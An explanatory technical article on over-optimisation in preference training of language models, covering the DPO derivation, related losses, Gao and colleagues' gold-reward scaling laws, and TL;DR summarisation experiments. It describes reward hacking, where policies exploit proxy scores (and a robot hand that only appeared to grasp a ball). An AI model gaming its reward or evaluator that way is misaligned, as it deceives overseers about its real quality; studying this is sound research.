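# Over-optimisation in direct preference training of language models, and how robust the training objectives are

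## What is preference training, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

Preference training is a stage in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Before this stage, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second model on the judgements to score any answer, and then tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct methods skip the second model and tune the language model on the judgements themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, is the most familiar of these methods.

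Developers can push either kind of training too far. More training on preferences improves the model's answers at first, but after some point the model keeps fitting the preference data more closely while its answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In RLHF it has a fairly simple explanation. The scoring model makes errors, and hard optimisation leads the language model to produce answers that the scoring model wrongly rates highly. DPO has no separate scoring model, yet the answers of models trained with it decline in much the same way. Why this is puzzling depends on what DPO minimises and where that formula comes from.

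### From comparisons to a reward

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of human-written answers, which only loosely corresponds to writing well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor examples along with good ones. Comparisons are also often cheaper to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

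The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w and l for "winning" and "losing"). The language model under training is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write this probability as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

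To get from comparisons to scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) compares the reward to a chess player's Elo rating. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the differences between rewards. The model also puts all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent people preferring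 A to B, B to C, and C to A.

A reward model is a network that estimates r. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned language model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on the human comparisons to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the network scores the preferred answer y_w well above the rejected answer y_l. This is logistic regression on reward differences.

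RLHF then tunes the policy to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves probability onto answers the reference model would seldom give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, which is a precaution against over-optimisation.

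Because text comes in discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly through the sampled answers. Instead, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the policy and scores them. This requires running several large models at once, and the tuning is known to be unstable.

### Deriving DPO

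DPO starts from the same objective and removes the reinforcement learning by algebra. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times KL has a closed form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², about 7.4. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substitution confirms the solution, because for any policy π the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt.

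The formula is of little direct use, since nobody can sum over every possible answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference in reward between two answers to one prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is

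r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βh

h = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The quantity h is the margin. It measures how much more the policy has raised the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, than it has raised the rejected one. Putting βh in place of the reward difference in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for a single pair, which training averages over the dataset:

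−log σ(βh)

Training no longer uses reinforcement learning. It needs only the probabilities that two models give to two fixed texts, so it requires no sampling. The expression β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) replaces the reward model's score and is usually called the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. Reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and under those assumptions every group of such functions includes one with the implicit form.

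Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of β · σ(−βh). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so h = 0 and the weight is β/2. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, and rises towards β as the implicit reward favours the rejected answer more strongly. In the DPO paper's experiments, training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

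Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward in RLHF minimises the reward-model loss. This result concerns the exact minimum, so we can infer little from it about a large network trained on finite data and stopped part-way. The KL penalty also works differently in DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accurately describes it as implicitly integrated through the reference model, but no term in the DPO loss measures the KL divergence, and the reference model enters only through the answers in the dataset. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that the regularisation direct methods apply differs in general from the KL penalty in the original objective.

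DPO in this form is an offline method. It trains on a fixed set of answers, while online methods train on answers sampled from the current policy. DPO remains a standard starting point for offline work. Zhang (2026), for example, builds on it and compares against it in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, but notes that iterative versions have done better on academic benchmarks.

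### One family of losses

The logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, but direct methods can use other losses. Tang and colleagues observed that learning from preference pairs is a binary classification problem, predicting which of two answers won, and that statisticians have long had convex loss functions for such problems. In this framing, a direct method minimises the average of g(z) over the preference pairs, where z = βh and g is a convex function. The three most studied methods differ only in their choice of g.

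| Method | g(z) | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. The loss for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is flat beyond z = 1. The loss for identity preference optimisation (IPO) rises again when a pair's margin overshoots its target, so training then reduces that margin.

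The original papers use somewhat different notation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the IPO loss as (h − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the regularisation strength. This matches (z − 1)² up to a constant factor if β = 2τ. The same paper traces the SLiC loss in the table to a later refinement that added the reference model; the original SLiC also had a supervised component. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the convex family ΨPO, but Azar and colleagues use that name for a different objective, in which Ψ is a non-decreasing function of the probability that people prefer an answer. IPO is the case where Ψ leaves that probability unchanged.

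A worked example shows what all three losses have in common. It uses β = 0.1 and measures changes in log-probability in nats; an increase of one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. Before training, h = 0 and the DPO loss is 0.693. Suppose training raises the preferred answer by 2 nats, making it about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and lowers the rejected answer by 3 nats, making it about one-twentieth as likely. Then h = 2 − (−3) = 5, z = βh = 0.5, and the DPO loss falls to log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.474.

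Suppose instead that the preferred answer falls by 5 nats and the rejected answer by 10. The policy is now about 150 times less likely to give the preferred answer, but h = −5 − (−10) = 5, and the loss is again 0.474. The IPO loss is 0.25 in both cases, and the SLiC loss is 0.5 in both. Each loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can be the same whether the policy has learned to give the better answer or has moved its probability to texts outside the pair. This distinction matters a good deal for explaining why quality falls.

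### What over-optimisation means

The idea of over-optimisation is older than language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) introduces it through Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. This score tracks quality well enough on ordinary answers, but a policy trained to increase it drifts towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. Experimenters can observe this by using a gold reward, a second score that they treat as the truth and keep out of training. The proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who were the first to study this effect at length, named it reward over-optimisation.

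The term does not carry over directly to DPO. A reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy and changes with every update. By the derivation above, the policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward throughout training, so it has nothing left to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that reward hacking (raising a score by means its designers did not intend) is not well defined for direct methods, but they keep the vocabulary because the curves look alike.

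Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a preference signal when doing so no longer improves, or lowers, the quality the signal stands for. This definition leaves out the reward model so that it covers both RLHF, where the signal is the proxy reward, and direct methods, where the signal is the policy's agreement with the preference pairs, as measured by the loss. Quality must be measured independently of the training loss. Most of the experiments use a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a stated baseline answer.

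Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, although the literature often treats them as the same. A model overfits when its loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on held-out pairs of the same kind. The answers in those pairs were written by people or other models, whereas over-optimisation concerns the answers the policy itself writes. A policy could in principle keep getting better at ranking other writers' answers while its own got worse. Conversely, a few mislabelled pairs with large margins can raise the held-out loss of a policy whose answers are still improving. Repeating the data cannot fully explain over-optimisation, since Rafailov and colleagues often saw quality decline before the model had finished its first pass through the dataset.

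Azar and colleagues use "overfitting" for a failure that combines fitting noise in the data with drifting from the reference model. Suppose that 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B. A dataset with one judgement per pair will usually record A as the winner, and even three independent judges would all choose A about half the time. The data then look as if A always wins. DPO can keep lowering its loss on such a pair by making B less likely relative to A, so in the limit the policy never gives answer B, whatever the value of β. The policy has then fitted an accident of sampling, and it drifts because the reference model no longer constrains it.

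At first, it was unclear whether DPO suffered from over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues ended the 2023 paper by asking what form over-optimisation would take in direct training, and whether a slight drop in their dialogue model's win rate late in training was an example.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from Reddit summaries

Most experiments on over-optimisation in preference training use one task, summarising posts from the website Reddit. Users often end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and researchers had gathered about three million posts with such summaries. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. They then paid people to compare summaries of the same post by how faithfully each conveys the post to someone who can read only the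 summary, and published 64,832 of these comparisons. The hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Since even careful readers disagree on roughly a quarter of the comparisons, any method trained on this data learns from a noisy signal.

Summarisation suited preference training because the quality of a summary is hard to measure in other ways. ROUGE, the standard automatic metric, compares a summary with a reference summary and correlates poorly with human judgement. News articles were the more common test, but Stiennon and colleagues found them too easy to game, because their judges preferred the first three sentences of an article to the dataset's reference summaries. Simple copying does badly on Reddit posts. The texts are also short, so generating and judging many summaries is quick, and every post comes with a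 human summary that can be the baseline for a win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues later used TL;DR to compare DPO with PPO, with the language model GPT-4 as judge. They reported win rates against the human summaries of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Other papers then kept using the task, largely so that their results would be comparable.

The choice has two drawbacks. First, judges may favour longer summaries because they cover more. The 24-to-48-token filter limits this effect but does not remove it. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on feedback learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which judges preferred them to the human ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Second, writing a two-sentence summary tests little of what people now ask language models to do. Some evidence suggests, however, that the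 decline is not specific to this task. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) experimented mainly with TL;DR and Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, but they report similar trends with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

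## How is over-optimisation measured?

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing how far training has moved each policy from the reference model and how good the policy's answers are. Stiennon and colleagues measured both for summarisation models. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that the policies ended up at different distances from the reference model. People then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but people chose the policy's summaries less often, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Optimising ROUGE produced the same rise and fall in quality, with an earlier and much lower peak.

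*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible answers, a to e, which is small enough to calculate exactly.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |

The score ranks a, b and c correctly but overrates d and e, which the reference model rarely gives. The simplest way to optimise against such a score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The averages for this example are as follows.

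| n | 1 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Average true quality | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

Answer e wins whenever it appears, and it appears in 4% of batches of 8 but in over 99% of batches of 1,000. The score is equally wrong about e at every batch size, but the error does little harm in small batches because e rarely appears in them. Training with a progressively weaker KL penalty has the same effect. If the policy follows the closed-form solution from the DPO derivation, true quality peaks at about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 by β = 0.05.

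### A gold reward model in place of people

In a real experiment nobody knows the true quality of every answer, and each point on a curve like Stiennon and colleagues' requires many human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these comparisons in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model instead of human judges to provide the gold reward.

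The researchers began with a GPT-3-type policy of 1.2 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The prompts were varied general instructions, not Reddit posts. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both answers in each pair and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back 10% of these for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

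The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this is meant to imitate reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The design is easier than real life in one respect, because the gold model labels the same pair the same way every time, whereas human judges often disagree.

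### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling they didn't have to estimate this divergence, because it has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers gives a KL divergence from the initial policy of log n − (n − 1)/n. If the initial policy's answers are ranked from lowest to highest score, the position u of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the likelihood of an answer at position u by that factor. KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, and the formula follows because log u averages −1/n over those answers. At n = 1,000, KL is about 5.9 nats and its square root, d, is about 2.4.

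The formula holds for any reward model and prompt, as long as no two answers tie. In the five-answer example, ties occur constantly, and the true divergence cannot exceed log 200, about 5.3 nats, however large n is.

With R for the gold reward, the researchers found that these curves fitted their results:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a determines the early gains and b determines the later losses.

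The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the reward equals a²/(4b). The reward returns to its starting value at d = a/b, twice as far out. (a/(2b) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though a caption in the paper labels it as the maximum gold score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where R equals b·d. The reward returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out. This curve cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without that flaw, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

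Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These are not the paper's fitted values.

| KL (nats) | d | n required | R, best-of-n | R, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 7.4 | about 10²⁴ | out of reach | 1.48 |
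| 100 | 10.0 | about 10⁴⁴ | out of reach | 1.39 |

The gold reward peaks here at a KL of 4 nats for best-of-n sampling and about 55 nats for reinforcement learning. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it.

A curve with two free constants can fit a hump fairly easily, so a successful prediction is more convincing evidence than a good fit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the gold reward well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants on low-KL data and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose the form of the curve. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

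### What moves the peak

As proxies grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the highest achievable gold reward rose. In reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed with proxy size, so the improvement came from the fall in b. Small changes in b have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.48 to 1.86.

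Training on more comparisons also helped, as long as they were new. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation followed the same pattern.

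Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This evidence is at most suggestive because they tested only two sizes.

The result on the KL penalty is more surprising, because the penalty is partly meant to prevent over-optimisation. When the researchers varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A policy trained with a strong penalty stopped at some distance, and its gold reward there was about the same as an unpenalised policy's at that distance. In this setting, the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score for a given KL, but with no measurable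 gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy can change at each update, so even their runs without a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

Gao and colleagues also considered what a and b might represent. Suppose that the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold reward on average. Such noise makes the proxy overestimate the gold reward of the selected answers, but it never makes the gold reward fall, so the decline must have another cause. They think it is mostly the policy moving to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were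 always better in that data, the proxy might learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra length stopped helping. On this reading, noise reduces a, and unreliable scores on unfamiliar answers produce b.

### Measuring quality when there is no proxy

Because direct methods have no separate proxy score to compare with a gold one, experimenters plot quality against the KL divergence from the reference model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat this divergence as a budget that training uses up. A DPO run involves no sampling, so experimenters have to estimate the divergence separately, from answers drawn from the trained policy. To measure quality, they can use a language model as judge, a gold reward model or human judges.

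Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold reward with GPT-4's win rate against the dataset's own summaries, and the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning fitted it well. Such a judge costs little to run and had no part in producing the training labels. Its best-known weakness is a preference for longer answers, which human judges share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, notes that reward models can also pick up this bias, and that evaluators have widely adopted length-controlled comparisons as a result. The 2023 paper on DPO reported that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, unless the prompt also asked about conciseness. Since DPO tends to lengthen answers during training, this bias would usually hide a decline in quality, so a fall in a judge's win rate is somewhat stronger evidence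 of a decline than a rise is of an improvement.

People labelled the TL;DR pairs, but GPT-4 judged the results. If their tastes differ, a policy that learns the human labellers' taste ever more closely could also lose ground with GPT-4 without getting any worse by the labellers' standard. In addition, the same change in quality changes the win rate less when a policy is already far ahead of its baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one extra point of reward adds 23 percentage points to the win rate of a policy that is level with its baseline, but only 7 to that of a policy already 2 points ahead. Two papers with different baselines can therefore report quite different declines for the same policy.

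Using the same gold reward model to label the training pairs and to score the policy removes the mismatch between the two. Any decline in the score is then a decline by the standard that produced the labels, and the experimenter can score as many answers as the available compute allows. The drawback is that quality now means whatever the gold model rewards. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The experiment therefore records an error as an improvement in this case, though one riddle shows little about the average.

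Errors like this matter most when the models share them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the policy, the proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3-type networks. If the policy drifts towards answers that the gold model also overrates, the measured decline is too small. The researchers list correlation between reward models as one reason synthetic results might not carry over to real settings. They say the main limitation is that the design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

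Human judgement comes closest to the intended target, but it is slow and noisy. Detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 comparisons for each of the two policies, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Rafailov and colleagues tested three objectives at seven values of β and three model sizes, which makes 63 models, not counting intermediate checkpoints. Evaluating each with 1,500 comparisons would require about 95,000 in total, more than the whole set that Stiennon and colleagues published. People can also reward the appearance of quality. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

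### Why KL cannot compare unlike methods

KL is a reasonable horizontal axis when the method stays the same. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends against KL within best-of-n sampling and within reinforcement learning, but they advise against using it to compare the two, because it measures how much a policy has changed, whether or not the change is related to the reward.

Policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model can differ greatly in output quality. If a policy learns to open every summary with a harmless phrase that the reference model would use once in 150 answers, and otherwise writes as before, its KL divergence is log 150, or about 5 nats. Picking the best of 400 answers also gives a KL divergence of about 5 nats, but can make the output much better or much worse. KL divergence also grows at different rates under different methods. In best-of-n sampling it grows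 with the logarithm of n, because every answer still comes from the initial policy. In reinforcement learning each update starts from the previous one, and without a penalty KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Direct methods can't be compared this way because their implicit reward changes along with the policy. If one direct method has a higher win rate than another at the same KL, it has gained more from the same amount of movement, as measured by KL, but this doesn't establish that the two have optimised equally hard. It is safer to compare the best quality each method reaches and how much of that quality remains at the end of training.

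### Do benchmarks predict quality after optimisation?

Researchers who use a reward model as a proxy or a judge usually choose one that does well on a benchmark, which measures how often the model scores the better answer higher in a set of answers of known quality. The question is whether a policy optimised against a high-scoring reward model will produce good answers.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. The earlier *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had a weak positive correlation with policy performance, and that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The slides for the 2024 paper report that, for a fixed labelling budget, collecting more answers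 per prompt improved the evaluation more than adding prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, went with lower performance after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. To test how well the score predicted results in best-of-n sampling, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidate answers on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) had found a similar relationship on code and mathematics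 problems with a different policy.

The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the trained policy's performance was much less clear for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to policies about as good as the DPO one. Whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model mattered more than the benchmark score. When they came from different starting models, performance dropped significantly, and some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all.

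Neither test covers much over-optimisation. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original policy, while Gao and colleagues' experiments reached 6 to 10 nats. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any decline after the peak. They did include prompted language models on the benchmark itself, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and the best dedicated reward model scored 84.1. But the PPO runs used only reward models that shared the policy's tokeniser, so they give no direct evidence of how well a judge such as GPT-4 rates answers from an over-optimised policy.

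The density n·u^(n−1) may explain why a good benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how a reward model performs under heavy optimisation. With n = 16, the selected answer comes from the top 5% by score only 56% of the time, so a reward model that orders ordinary answers correctly will do well. With n = 1,000, it comes from the top 0.5% more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary answers then matters little compared with whether the highest-scoring answers are good, and a benchmark that averages over typical pairs contains few answers with such high scores.

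Several recent proposals examine high-scoring answers or failures instead of averages. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a pessimistic evaluation, which emphasises a reward model's shortcomings, predicts downstream performance better than its average score does. The standard method compares mean proxy reward with mean gold reward, which can miss disagreements about high-scoring answers, the ones that influence the policy most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the full distributions of the two rewards, using 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps. It standardises the scores first so that a difference in scale alone doesn't count as a disagreement.

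*Whether or Where?* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n sampling. It takes a set of answers whose true quality is known, estimates how quality varies with an answer's rank by score, and uses the result to predict when a larger n is likely to make the chosen answer worse. The estimate depends only on the ranking, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect it. The method needs true quality labels for answers near the top of the ranking. These are easy to get where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but for summaries they require the human judgements that the gold reward model was introduced to avoid.

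## What happens when DPO is trained for longer on the same data?

β and model size, among other factors, affect how early and how far quality falls during DPO training. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained 63 policies on TL;DR using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β.

### The summarisation experiment

Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters as the policies. They first fine-tuned each one on TL;DR summaries, then trained it for one epoch (a single pass) on a version of the dataset with about 92,000 preference pairs. Every run used the same learning rate and a batch size of 128 pairs. At evenly spaced points in the epoch, each policy summarised 256 posts that it had not trained on, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset.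 The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because language models used as judges tend to favour one position.

At the end of the epoch, all the policies had seen the same data, but β had let some drift further than others. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and was lower for policies that had drifted further. Individual runs followed a similar pattern over time. With weak regularisation, most runs reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch, then their win rate fell while their KL divergence kept growing.

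A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates. The learning rate reached its full value after the first 150 updates, so a run that peaked at this point had trained at the full rate for only about 30. But because the checkpoints are far apart, a run whose best measured win rate came at 25% could have peaked at almost any time in the first half of the epoch.

DPO and SLiC gave similar results. For the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence and declined less, as Azar and colleagues had predicted from the shape of its loss.

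At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, and its win rate was lower and began to fall almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. In RLHF, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one, but that a larger proxy reward model allowed a higher peak. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a larger network enlarges both. Size may therefore help in DPO because it improves the reward model, which would reconcile the two results, although this experiment could not vary the two separately.

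The individual measurements are noisy. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so two checkpoints would have to differ by about 9 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Testing both on the same posts may lower that threshold somewhat. Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported no error bars, because of the cost. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards also exaggerates the later decline, since the highest of several noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck.

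Noise of this kind would not produce the same hump for all three losses, so the general pattern is well supported. The finer details are less certain, because the noise could easily hide, for example, a fall of several points in the win rate of the largest IPO policies.

### Does quality follow a scaling law?

The curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), also described the win rates of these policies fairly well. Its root mean square error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

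An invented example shows why the data can rule out one quadratic but not the other. Suppose three curves start at zero and share the same peak, a win-rate gain of 20 percentage points at a distance of 1. The table gives each curve's gain in points at different distances.

| Distance relative to the peak | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(a − b·log d) | 11.9 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 20 | 19.4 | 17.8 |
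| Quadratic in d | 8.8 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 20 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Quadratic in KL | 2.4 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 20 | 13.7 | −11.3 |

Because KL is d², a quadratic in KL contains d⁴ and falls steeply past the peak. Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance, the other two curves differ by at most 3 points, which is about the standard error of a single win rate. They could be even closer in a real fit, since each curve's peak would be fitted separately. They separate clearly only further out. At twice the peak distance, the first still has a gain of 12 points and the second has none.

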